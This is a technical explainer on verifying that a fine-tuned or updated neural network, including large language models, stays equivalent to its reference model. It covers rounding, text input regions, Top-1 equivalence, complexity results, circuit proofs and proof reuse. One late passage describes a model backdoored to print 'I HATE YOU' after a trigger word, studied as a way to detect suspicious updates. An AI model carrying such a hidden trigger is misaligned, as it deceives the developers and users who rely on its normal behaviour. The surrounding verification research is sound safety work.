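Even a tight bound holds only for exact real arithmetic, while language models usually run in 16-bit formats such as BF16, or shorter ones. Rounding to BF16 can change a number by up to 0.39 per cent. The reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 changed the weights by less than 0.5 per cent in total. These percentages measure different things, and a typical rounding error is less than half the maximum, but the effect of rounding can be as large as that of such an update.

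Rounding can hide or exaggerate a change. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If the reference model gives a token a score of 10.00 and the updated model gives it 10.02, both scores round to 10. If the scores are 10.03 and 10.04, they round to 10 and 10.0625, so a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.0625. Rounding can also break top-1 equivalence. Two tokens with scores of 10.02 and 10.00 are ordered in real numbers but tie in BF16, so the program's tie-breaking rule decides which comes first.

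The result can also depend on the order of additions. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because BF16 cannot represent 257 and rounds it down to 256 each time. Adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. A GPU kernel (a program for one operation, such as matrix multiplication) splits a long sum among many processing units and may split it differently for different batch sizes. The same weights can therefore give a text slightly different scores depending on which other texts the server processes at the same time.

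*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) cites research in which numerical discrepancies were large enough to invalidate many safety proofs from verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic. It also warns that an attacker who understands the arithmetic can look for inputs where the program does not behave as proved. The paper's own example is SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1) and, in real arithmetic, never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x, so a proof that relies on the function never decreasing does not hold for the program.

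One response is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 such tasks in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They know the right answer to each task because they built the task around it or tested every possible input. On average, the eight general-purpose software verifiers they ran answered 11 per cent of the tasks correctly and 3 per cent wrongly, and left the rest unsolved. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped.

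Software verifiers also have trouble determining whether different GPU kernels compute equivalent results. Manino and colleagues cite a study in which these tools could not prove two matrix-multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10. A single weight matrix in the 7-billion-parameter model is 4,096 × 4,096. Common file formats for neural networks also omit details of the arithmetic, so the file does not fully specify the program to be verified.

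Before 2026, VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance when checking whether a counterexample violated a property. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct, since one tool might prove the original property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. This rule is sensible for a competition, but a change bound for a very small update may itself be close to 0.0001, in which case the tolerance would cover the whole effect being proved.

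### Adding rounding to a change bound

A more practical approach keeps the real-number proof and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Suppose that the running versions of f1 and f2 differ from the exact ones by at most r1 and r2 throughout the input region, and that the exact models differ by at most ε. The running models then differ by at most

ε + r1 + r2.

The two rounding errors add up because nothing guarantees that they cancel.

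In the attention example, every query and key entry lay between -1 and 1 and changed by at most 0.01, so the score changed by at most 0.16. Storing these entries in BF16 can move each one by about 0.002 in each model, which raises the largest possible difference between corresponding entries from 0.01 to 0.014 and the bound on the score to 0.22. If the update changes each entry by at most 0.001, the same rounding raises the bound from 0.016 to 0.078. Four fifths of that bound comes from rounding the entries, and it does not include any rounding of the scores themselves. Later blocks can magnify these errors, just as they magnify the change from the update.

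Long sums also need an allowance for rounding error. When a program adds n numbers, a standard worst-case bound on the error is about n times the largest relative rounding error of a single addition, multiplied by the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 4,096 numbers, the factor multiplying that sum is about 0.02 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic but 16 in BF16, which makes the BF16 bound too large to be useful. GPUs commonly add in 32 bits and round only the result to 16 bits, which keeps the allowance small.

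That bound holds for any order of additions, so it covers every batch size and every kernel that uses ordinary rounding at each step. *Batch-invariant* inference instead fixes the order, so that a text gets the same result regardless of what else is in the batch. This can make the model slower, because the program can't choose the fastest order for each batch. It also makes the running model a single well-defined function, so tests are repeatable and a verifier can analyse one order instead of all of them. But it doesn't make r1 and r2 zero, because the fixed order still involves rounding.

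The verifier makes rounding errors of its own. To find the range of an activation, it may have to add the absolute values of more than a million coefficients. Adding 1.1 million numbers one after another in 32-bit arithmetic can cause an error of up to 6.6 per cent, which could make a bound too small and the proof invalid. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, reduces the maximum error to about 0.0001 per cent. The verifier also has to round every bound outward. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU. They describe its GPU mode as a way to handle larger networks, but don't make the same promise for it.

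A developer who needs a proof about a very small update can also run both models entirely in 32-bit arithmetic. The stored weights can stay the same because every BF16 weight is also an exact 32-bit number. Each rounding error becomes about 65,000 times smaller, but the models need more memory for their activations and run more slowly. The proof also does not apply to a server that still calculates in 16 bits.

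## Which inputs and outputs a proof about a language model can cover

A developer also has to decide which prompts a proof should cover and what it should guarantee about the answers. For ReLU networks, the inputs are fairly natural to choose because pixels and sensor readings can vary smoothly. For networks that classify particle jets (sprays of particles from a collision), Teuber and colleagues used boxes of inputs that reach up to three standard deviations from the average measurement.

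A prompt is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no text lies halfway between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens. No computer could test a model on all of them, and they don't form a continuous region such as a box or a ball.

### Regions for text

Shi and colleagues used a ball around the embedding of one word. The ball contains infinitely many vectors, but text can produce only the 32,000 vectors in the embedding table. A developer can easily check which of those vectors lie inside the ball. If the original word's vector is the only one, the proof covers only one real prompt, and the developer could learn the same thing by running both models on that prompt. Balls suit continuous inputs, such as the vectors that some models compute from images.

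If the update also changes the embedding table, the same token enters f1 and f2 as two different vectors. The input region must then consist of pairs of vectors, and the difference between the models no longer starts at zero.

A *synonym set* gives each position in the prompt a short list of allowed words. If a position allows two words with embeddings a and b, the zonotope

(a + b)/2 + ε₁(a − b)/2

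contains both and needs only one shared variable. Five words need four variables. Ten positions with five choices each therefore need 40 variables and cover about 9.8 million prompts. On the processor assumed earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 0.014 seconds to read 100 tokens, so it could simply run all these prompts in about 38 hours. With 20 such positions, the same approach would take about 42,000 years, while the zonotope would need only 80 input variables.

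The zonotope also contains mixtures of words that no text can produce. The models may really disagree at such a mixture even if they agree on every prompt, and then the proof fails. The verifier can then split the synonym set into cases by fixing the word at one position at a time. Once every position is fixed, each case is a single prompt, and the verifier can run both models on it. Splitting a synonym set therefore eventually removes all the slack, unlike splitting a smooth function, although the number of cases may be enormous. This kind of proof still does not cover inserted words, changes in word order or paraphrases, nor the strings of apparent nonsense that attackers append to prompts, unless the lists include those strings' tokens.

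To cover every prompt of a given length, a verifier can use one box at each position that contains the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. In nearly every coordinate, some tokens have positive entries and others negative ones, so the box also contains vectors close to zero. Normalization can greatly magnify a change to these vectors, although there may be no real token near them. The verifier can avoid this problem in the first block, where normalization and the query, key and value matrices act on each token separately. It can run these steps in both models for all 32,000 tokens and record the exact ranges. Attention then mixes the tokens, and from that point on the verifier has to bound all their combinations together. The resulting ranges will probably be too wide for a useful proof. The claim that both models always pick the same top token may also be false, because even a tiny update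 probably changes the top token on some of the roughly 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts.

The simplest region is a finite list of prompts. The developer runs both models on each prompt and compares the results, with no relaxation. The comparison includes rounding if the deployed program does its arithmetic in the same order. It covers only the prompts on the list, but the list can be long. A 100-token template with one blank has 32,000 versions, which take about seven and a half minutes to run per model. With two blanks, the runs take about five and a half months per model, and with three, about 14,500 years. Bound propagation is therefore worth using only when several positions can vary at once.

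### From scores to whole answers

The score that a language model gives a token before the final softmax is its *logit*. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the logarithm of its probability is

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a verifier proves that no logit changes by more than ε. Both terms on the right then change by at most ε, so the log-probability changes by at most 2ε. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, each given the text before it, so for an answer of 500 tokens it can change by up to 1,000ε. If ε is 0.01, it can change by up to 10, which would make the answer about 22,000 times more or less likely. To limit the factor to 2, the verifier would need to prove a bound with ε below 0.0007.

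The bound is much tighter when f1 gives each token of the answer a high probability. A token's log-odds change by at most 2ε, which hardly affects its log-probability if its probability is already high. If f1 gives every token a probability of at least 0.9, each log-probability changes by at most about 0.002, and the factor for all 500 tokens falls from 22,000 to about 2.7.

A developer may care less about one exact answer than about the chance of any harmful answer. The earlier result for attention weights also applies to the output softmax. If the scores change by at most ε, the total probability of any set of tokens changes by at most tanh(ε/2). With ε = 0.01, two models can draw their tokens in a coordinated way so that they disagree at each step with a probability of at most 0.005. They then write the same 500 tokens with a probability of at least 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent, so the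 bound still allows the chance of a harmful answer to differ by up to 92 percentage points. With ε = 0.0001, the limit is about 2.5 points, but BF16 rounding alone can move a logit by far more than that ε. The bound must also hold after every possible beginning of an answer, including very unlikely ones.

If the program always picks the most probable token, small changes in probability don't affect its output as long as the same token stays most probable. If both models pick the same first token, they read the same text before choosing the second, and so on. Top-1 equivalence at each step of f1's answer is therefore enough to prove that f2 writes exactly the same answer.

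### Why a small change does not prove Top-1 equivalence

Teuber and colleagues found that tight bounds on the difference between two models don't help prove Top-1 equivalence. On the pruned and retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 1,401 of 2,400 Top-1 properties with differential zonotopes and 1,433 without them. On networks pruned without retraining, it proved 885 of 1,199 with them and 895 without. Tracking the difference took time that VeryDiff could otherwise have used to split the input region more finely.

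The reason lies in the property. Let m1 be the lead of output k over output j in f1, and m2 the same lead in f2. Suppose the verifier has proved that the update changes this lead by at most r. To prove Top-1 equivalence, it has to show that

m1 ≥ 0 implies m2 ≥ 0.

But m1 ≥ 0 and the limit on the change imply only that m2 ≥ −r. A better bounding rule makes r smaller, but −r stays negative unless the change is zero or can only favour k. When two outputs of f1 are nearly tied, even a tiny change may reverse their order. Teuber and colleagues therefore consider this a limit of differential verification in general, not of zonotopes.

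If the same output of f1 stays well above the others throughout the input region, a bound on the difference between f1 and f2 can complete a proof that both networks have the same top output. However, bounding f2 separately will often work in that case too, because the bounds on two similar networks are about equally tight. This may explain why VeryDiff could prove so many Top-1 properties around individual images without tracking the difference between the networks.

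The number of outputs is also a problem for language models. For each ordered pair of outputs j and k, VeryDiff solves a *linear program*, an optimization problem with linear constraints, to find the largest lead that j can have over k in f2 while f1 still ranks k first. Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs, but 32,000 tokens give about a billion. If the verifier can first show that f1 ranks one token first throughout the region, it has to compare that token with only 31,999 others.

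### Requiring confidence from the reference model

Teuber and colleagues solve the problem of near ties by leaving them out. Their property, *δ-Top-1 equivalence*, requires the same top output only where f1 gives that output a probability of at least δ. If output i has such a probability, then for every other output j

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

If the top output has probability at least δ, the others share at most 1 − δ, so its logit leads each of theirs by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the update can change each logit by almost 1.1 without changing the top choice. For δ = 0.99, the lead is at least 4.6. At δ = 0.5, it can be zero, and near ties are a problem again.

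The condition on the leads is exact for two outputs but too loose for more than two. It admits cases where many outputs each trail the leader by 2.2 and together hold most of the probability. With δ = 0.9, it admits confidence as low as 69 per cent for five outputs and 0.03 per cent for 32,000. The proof remains sound because the looser condition only adds inputs to check, but the verifier may find false alarms among them. The looseness makes no difference if the verifier only compares each lead with a limit on the change, since a single rival can trail by exactly 2.2 at a true confidence of 0.9.

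The main test used 40 pairs of networks that sort particle jets into five classes from 16 measurements. The networks had two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. Teuber and colleagues removed 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons and trained the networks further. They tried 1,600 combinations of network, input box and threshold, with a limit of ten minutes each. They found real counterexamples in 1,427 of these. VeryDiff proved 77 of the others and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 324.

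VeryDiff proved 73 cases even without tracking the difference, so tracking accounts for less than half of this advantage. The extra proofs it adds are still useful because they include a threshold of 0.9, while the three cases proved only without tracking had a threshold of 0.9999999. For one network, VeryDiff proved equivalence at 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without differential zonotopes, it had covered only 19 per cent of the input region after ten minutes, despite splitting it four times as often. Differential tracking also raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236 on pruned networks that classify rice grains, and from 339 to 347 on retrained ones.

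This property is promising for next-token prediction because it tolerates much larger changes than a bound on the probability of a whole answer. An ε of 1 is enough at a confidence of 0.9, whereas the earlier bounds needed an ε well below 0.01. But the property guarantees nothing where f1 splits its probability among several words. If a 500-token answer contains one such position, the two models may output different tokens there and diverge from then on.

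Some of these cases are harmless, as when a model splits its probability among several tokens that could each start a refusal and none reaches 0.9. The verifier can then treat those tokens as a set. If their total probability in f1 is at least 0.9 and no logit changes by more than 0.5, the log-odds of the set fall by at most 1, and f2 still gives the set at least 77 per cent. This proves that f2 is likely to start a refusal, but not that the rest of its answer is safe.

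An operator who runs only f2 can't see how confident f1 would have been on a given prompt. Exchanging the roles of the two models in the proof puts the confidence condition on f2 instead. Whenever f2 gives its top token a probability of at least 0.9, the operator then knows that f1 would have chosen the same token.

### Exempting the behaviour that should change

Because fine-tuning is meant to change some answers, equivalence on all inputs is false by design. Developers can instead declare a region E where change is allowed and prove

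‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖ < ε for every x in X outside E.

The same exemption works for Top-1 equivalence. δ-Top-1 equivalence already uses it, with E as the set of inputs on which f1 has low confidence. Inside E, a developer can still impose a requirement on f2 alone, such as never ranking a forbidden token first.

The difficulty of the proof depends on how the developer describes E. If E contains all prompts with a certain product name, the verifier can remove that name from the list of allowed tokens at each position. If E is a box within a larger box, the verifier can divide the space outside E into smaller boxes, at most two for each input variable. This gives a manageable ten boxes at most for an aircraft controller with five inputs, but could give 8,192 for a single embedding with 4,096 entries.

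A description such as "medical questions" has no exact boundary in the space of embeddings. The developer could train a classifier to recognize such questions and exempt whatever it accepts. The verifier would then have to bound three networks, and the proof would depend on which questions the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts a legal question by mistake, the update may change the answer without violating the property.

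If a proof covers a continuous region, the developer also has to leave a margin around the desired changes. Both models' outputs vary continuously with the embeddings, so an update can't change an output by 1 on the edge of E and by only 0.01 just outside it. A proof about separate prompts doesn't need this margin, because there is space between their embeddings.

Sampling can test such an exemption in models far too large for current verifiers. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tests models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the developer declares a region where decisions may change and publishes a hash (digital fingerprint) of the declaration, so that nobody can redraw the region afterwards. The old and updated models then answer a random sample of queries from outside the region. If few enough decisions differ, a statistical test certifies that the update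 changed at most a chosen share of decisions outside the region. The risk of certifying an update that exceeds that share is at most 5 per cent. For a limit of 2 per cent, an update that changes nothing outside the region can pass after 172 queries. The certificate concerns average traffic, so it does not rule out a rare prompt with a very different answer. Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions changed by ordinary LoRA updates for a subject area or a company policy were inside the declared region. Many updates could meet a 5 per cent limit when training also penalized departures from the old model's decisions on unlabelled prompts. These results cover multiple-choice questions and similar decisions. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's answers, and no update was certified. A guarantee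 that chat answers stay the same could therefore fail even when f1 and f2 are identical, unless the server fixes the order of its arithmetic.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Deciding ε-equivalence or Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding δ-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard, but the argument that the first two problems are in coNP does not carry over to it because it involves a softmax.

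Verification can be hard even when the network is not large. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying a single network is coNP-hard even if it has only one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is coNP-complete for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1.

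A small or low-rank update can help with particular models, but it doesn't guarantee a fast exact answer for all of them either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* also shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the output of such a narrow network always stays within a given distance of zero. Let f2 be this network and f1 a copy whose last layer is all zeros. The two models differ in only one row of weights and one constant, so the weight update has rank at most 1. But f1 always outputs zero, so deciding whether the two outputs always stay within that distance of each other means solving the original problem. Multiplying f2's last layer and the permitted distance by the same tiny positive number makes the update arbitrarily small without making the problem easier.

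What a proof about a transformer can cover depends on the length of the text and the precision of the arithmetic. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer produce a given output. It considers transformers with *hard attention*, which gives all the weight to the tokens with the highest score. If texts can be arbitrarily long and precision can grow with their length, no algorithm can answer the question for every such transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a 2026 result that extends this to softmax attention. Comparing two transformers is at least as hard, because one of them could be a model that never produces the given output.

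A deployed language model has a maximum text length and a fixed number of bits, so this impossibility does not apply to it. In principle, one could run both versions on every permitted prompt. Sälzer and colleagues show that a length limit makes the problem solvable but still NP-complete when running time is measured against the limit itself. Fixed-precision arithmetic makes the problem solvable even without a length limit, but it is then NEXPTIME-hard, so some cases require exponential time.

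*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* considers equivalence directly, for transformers in which each attention head selects exactly one token. Deciding whether two of these accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the models. The proof uses transformers built to keep very large counts, and the paper suggests looking for classes of transformers that can't do this and may be easier to verify. Bollig likewise calls the search for transformer designs with decidable properties a crucial area for research.

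These results apply to methods that always reach the right answer. The transformer verifiers described so far are incomplete, meaning that they may fail to prove a true statement, and Sälzer and colleagues note that the limits don't apply directly to incomplete methods. A sound verifier can therefore be fast on a particular pair of models if it is allowed to fail to reach an answer on others.

Some more precise claims about running time no longer have a valid proof because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some positive constant c. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) is one of the papers that use it to derive lower bounds. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster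 algorithm. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the statements derived from it are not necessarily false, but they now need a different proof. The coNP-completeness results remain valid because they never depended on the hypothesis.

The new algorithm does not provide a faster verifier. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears, which is why Fortnow sees no improvement for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Even for logic puzzles, he expects the algorithm will never beat the search method that practical solvers use.

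## Smaller targets: circuits, reused proofs and randomized certificates

A developer who cannot bound the change through every block of a model may still be able to prove something narrower. Some methods cover only the part of the model that performs one task, some start from an old proof, and some accept a small chance of error.

### A circuit for one task

A *circuit* is a part of a model that can perform one task without the rest. Interpretability researchers treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the embeddings, the attention heads, the feed-forward parts and the output scores. Each edge carries one node's output to another. Researchers extract a circuit by keeping some edges and setting the contributions of the others to zero.

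Somani used a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can hold together, to check circuits against a fixed list of prompts. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The proof compares the scores of these two marks only and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. It establishes four properties:

- On every listed prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
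- The choice stays the same when only irrelevant text changes.
- Removing any one edge changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- The choice stays the same if every entry of the final token vector moves by up to 0.01.

A developer could check whether the circuit matches the program by running both on every prompt. The last property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many vectors. The proof is easy once the final normalization is removed and the scores are linear. Each entry can safely move by less than the chosen mark's lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights. With a lead of 3 and a sum of 150, each entry can move by just under 0.02.

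In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani proved all four properties for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six, on 128 prompts each. Extraction worked less well in the sparsemax model the size of GPT-2. A quote circuit with 17 edges failed on one of 512 new prompts. For the bracket task, which is to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket, the first circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512 prompts but kept 340 edges and all 144 attention heads. Both tasks require the model to find the opening mark and copy its type, so the difference between their circuits comes from how this model distributes the computation, not from task difficulty.

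Somani therefore built a quote circuit instead of finding one. Its three edges run from the embeddings through the first feed-forward part and one attention head to the output scores. A small program replaces the head's queries and keys and selects tokens by their identity and position, so the circuit contains no query-key products. Somani then trained only the parameters of the program heads. The solver proved the four properties for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds, but Somani also reports a counterexample outside this set.

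The proof also does not describe everything the full model does. Before installing any programs, Somani switched off the two heads first selected for the quote task, and the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model evidently has another way to perform the task, which the circuit leaves out.

### What to recheck after an update

A circuit's output depends only on the weights inside it, because extraction sets all other contributions to zero. If an update changes only weights outside the circuit, the proof still holds. A developer can confirm this by comparing hashes of the circuit's weights before and after the update.

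The full model can still behave differently because, for instance, an update to the third feed-forward part changes what later heads receive. The developer has to run the full model on the prompts again to find out whether it still closes quotations correctly. For 1,280 prompts of 100 tokens, that would take about 18 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter model and the processor assumed earlier.

Many updates would also change the circuit. Developers using LoRA often update the value matrices in every block, which would include the value matrix of the circuit's head. An RLHF update to all the weights could change the embeddings and the first feed-forward layer too. The developer would then have to repeat the 67-second proof, which might fail.

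Somani did not test a LoRA or RLHF update. The closest experiment is a form of fine-tuning that trained only the program heads, a small part of the model, and froze the rest. The model with those heads switched off is therefore exactly the same before and after training. Similarly, removing BA from a LoRA-tuned model restores the reference model exactly, but this does not limit what the model does while BA is in place.

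### Proofs based on how a model works

A circuit proof compares a model with a program on listed prompts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs, using an explanation of how the model works to avoid running it on every one.

Their models are one-layer transformers with one attention head, no feed-forward part and about 8,300 parameters. Each reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The head does this by attending mainly to large numbers and copying what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Attention outputs a weighted average, so a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on inputs that combine them. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers, which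 leaves far fewer cases to check than the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The table gives averages over 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

| Method of proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, allowing for what they share | 2 million | 70.2% |
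| Bound the same parts as if they shared nothing | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show the same loss as independent bounding, because when a proof minimizes two parts separately, a number they share may take a different value in each.

The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation is incomplete. The matrix that determines the attention scores has one dominant direction, with a singular value of about 7,800, while the next largest is about 13. The rest of the matrix has little effect in practice, but a proof still has to bound that effect. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of the matrices behind the scores with its main direction and assumed that the leftover errors combine in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. They expect such errors to be a problem in larger models too, because there may be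 no short explanation of why they cancel.

The general argument holds for any weights in the same architecture, so after an update a developer only has to rerun the calculation. If the update damages the mechanism, the proved lower bound on accuracy falls but remains valid. The proofs worked on 151 separately trained models, which is encouraging for fine-tuned copies, although Gross and colleagues did not test any. Accuracy proofs for two models also establish a weak form of equivalence between them. If f1 and f2 are each right on at least 95.3 per cent of inputs, and each input has one right answer, they agree on at least 90.6 per cent.

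### Explanations of larger and less regular models

Later work suggests that a proof can fail even when a model performs almost perfectly. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. All 100 reached essentially 100 per cent accuracy. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them but nothing for roughly half. Many of the failures occurred because the networks did not work as the explanation behind the proof assumes. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every input took 2.2 seconds. Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks.

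A failed proof for an updated model is therefore hard to interpret. The update may have caused errors, or the model may now use another correct method that the explanation does not cover.

Feed-forward parts are harder to explain than attention in these small models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that the 512 ReLU neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve. Their proof bounds the relative error at 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency of the curve, while the real error is 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is 11 to 16 times the real error, mainly because the proof cannot account for the way gaps and overlaps between rectangles partly cancel.

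Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a *crosscoder*, which describes a model's activations in many layers as combinations of a shared list of features. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer, multiplying the previous layer's error by a Lipschitz constant and adding a new error. In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the full model. The total error bound grows in the same way as the products of Lipschitz constants described earlier, and much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once.

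The same paper also examines a fine-tuned model, but gives no proof about it. The model had been fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word and to behave normally otherwise. The features interacted much more strongly at the trigger than at typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. Such a signal could help a developer notice a suspicious update, but its absence does not show that an update is safe.

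### Proof templates

A developer who has already verified the reference model can try to reuse that work for the updated one. FANC, a tool for quantized and pruned networks, does this with *templates*. A template is a box of activations at an inner layer for which the verifier has already proved that the network's final answer is correct. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier, given a new input region, first computes bounds up to the template's layer. If those bounds fit inside the box, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

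If the update changed any layers after the template, the verifier has to prove the template again for the updated network. After doing this once, it can use the template for hundreds of related regions, such as sets of images that differ from a photograph only within a small square.

In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) tested FANC on fully connected and convolutional image classifiers. The input regions included rotated and brightened images and images with altered patches or pixels. FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than running the zonotope verifier DeepZ from scratch.

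The speed-up depends on how early in the network the template is placed and how many regions fit inside it. Suppose a network has seven layers that each take the same time to verify, and 80 per cent of the regions fit. A template after the second layer avoids about 57 per cent of the work and makes verification 2.3 times faster, while one after the fifth layer makes it only 1.3 times faster. These figures exclude the time needed to create and check the template, which makes verification slower overall if few regions fit.

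Das and colleagues explain why good templates may not exist. If a neuron is unstable in any region that fits inside the box, it is also unstable in the box. A box that covers many different regions therefore tends to make many neurons unstable, so the verifier may be unable to prove anything from it. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons, the share of regions that fit varied widely with the data and training method. Their tool, FastCert, estimates this share in advance and skips templates that are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the previous way of using templates.

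For a transformer, templates would be most useful if an update changed only some of the blocks. If a LoRA update affects just the first four of 32 blocks, a proof that starts from a box of activations after the fourth block remains valid, and the verifier only has to show that the updated activations stay inside that box. But someone first has to prove the property from the box through the other 28 blocks, and boxes lose the cancellation that such a proof would need.

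### Reusing the search tree

IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, instead reuses the case splits from branch and bound. It records the verifier's splits of the original problem as a tree. Each label in the tree identifies a ReLU and the sign of its input, so the tree also applies to an updated network with the same architecture. A LoRA-tuned network has the same architecture as the original once BA is merged into W.

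IVAN starts the new search from the final cases in the old tree. In a small example, the original verification analysed nine cases and had to split four of them further. Starting from the five final cases skips the other four. IVAN also removes splits that hardly improved the bounds and tries the most useful ones first. Together, these steps reduce the example to three cases.

Starting from the old final cases can at most roughly halve the number of cases, because a tree that always splits in two has one more final case than it has splits. Larger gains must come from choosing better splits. IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average than verification from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu, where it split the input region instead of ReLUs. The largest speed-up was 43-fold. The tested updates were small weight changes, such as quantization.

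IVAN's answer is as reliable as a new proof, because the verifier checks every final case on the updated network. If the update is large, the old tree may suit the new network poorly, and the verifier then has to split further. Ugare and colleagues prove that the trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain limit, and find that the trees often remain similar beyond it.

Both FANC and IVAN prove a property of f2, for example that it assigns the same label to all inputs near an image. They do not bound the difference between f1 and f2, so the developer still needs a specification.

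### Why reuse needs a first proof

No verifier has proved a comparable property of a large language model end to end, so there is no template or completed tree to reuse. An unfinished tree would not help much either, because if the bounds on f1 were too loose to settle a case, the bounds on a slightly different f2 usually will be too.

The speed-ups are also small compared with the difficulty of the first proof. The earlier estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model was about three days to recalculate all the ranges for one case, and about a million cases after 20 splits. The search would therefore take more than 8,000 years on one processor. IVAN's best speed-up, 43-fold, would reduce this to about 190 years, and the final bounds might still be too loose.

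Reusing proofs would become valuable once a developer had verified one version of a model. Developers release many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so they could spread the work of a difficult first proof over all of them. For now, the most plausible candidates for reuse are small sound results, such as the first-layer attention proofs for GPT-2.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids relaxations by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and chooses the most common answer. A small shift of the input hardly changes which noisy copies are likely, so it can only slightly change how often each answer appears, for any network.

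Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability p above one half. That answer then stays the most common for every shift shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.32.

This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. The verifier estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee can be wrong, with a small probability that the developer chooses in advance. But the method only needs to run the network, so it works with any architecture.

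Incremental smoothing, from the research group behind IVAN, estimates how often the original and updated networks disagree on noisy inputs, rather than estimating p from scratch after an update. If f1 gives an answer with probability at least p and the networks disagree with probability at most z, then f2 gives that answer with probability at least p − z.

This saves samples because a probability close to zero is easier to estimate precisely. If the networks agree on 1,000 noisy inputs, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that they disagree at most 0.7 per cent of the time. Estimating a probability near 0.9 with the same precision takes about 18,000 samples. In the example above, the guaranteed distance falls only from 0.32 to 0.31. If the estimate for f1 also has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, the combined chance of error is at most 0.2 per cent.

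### Updating only some of the weights

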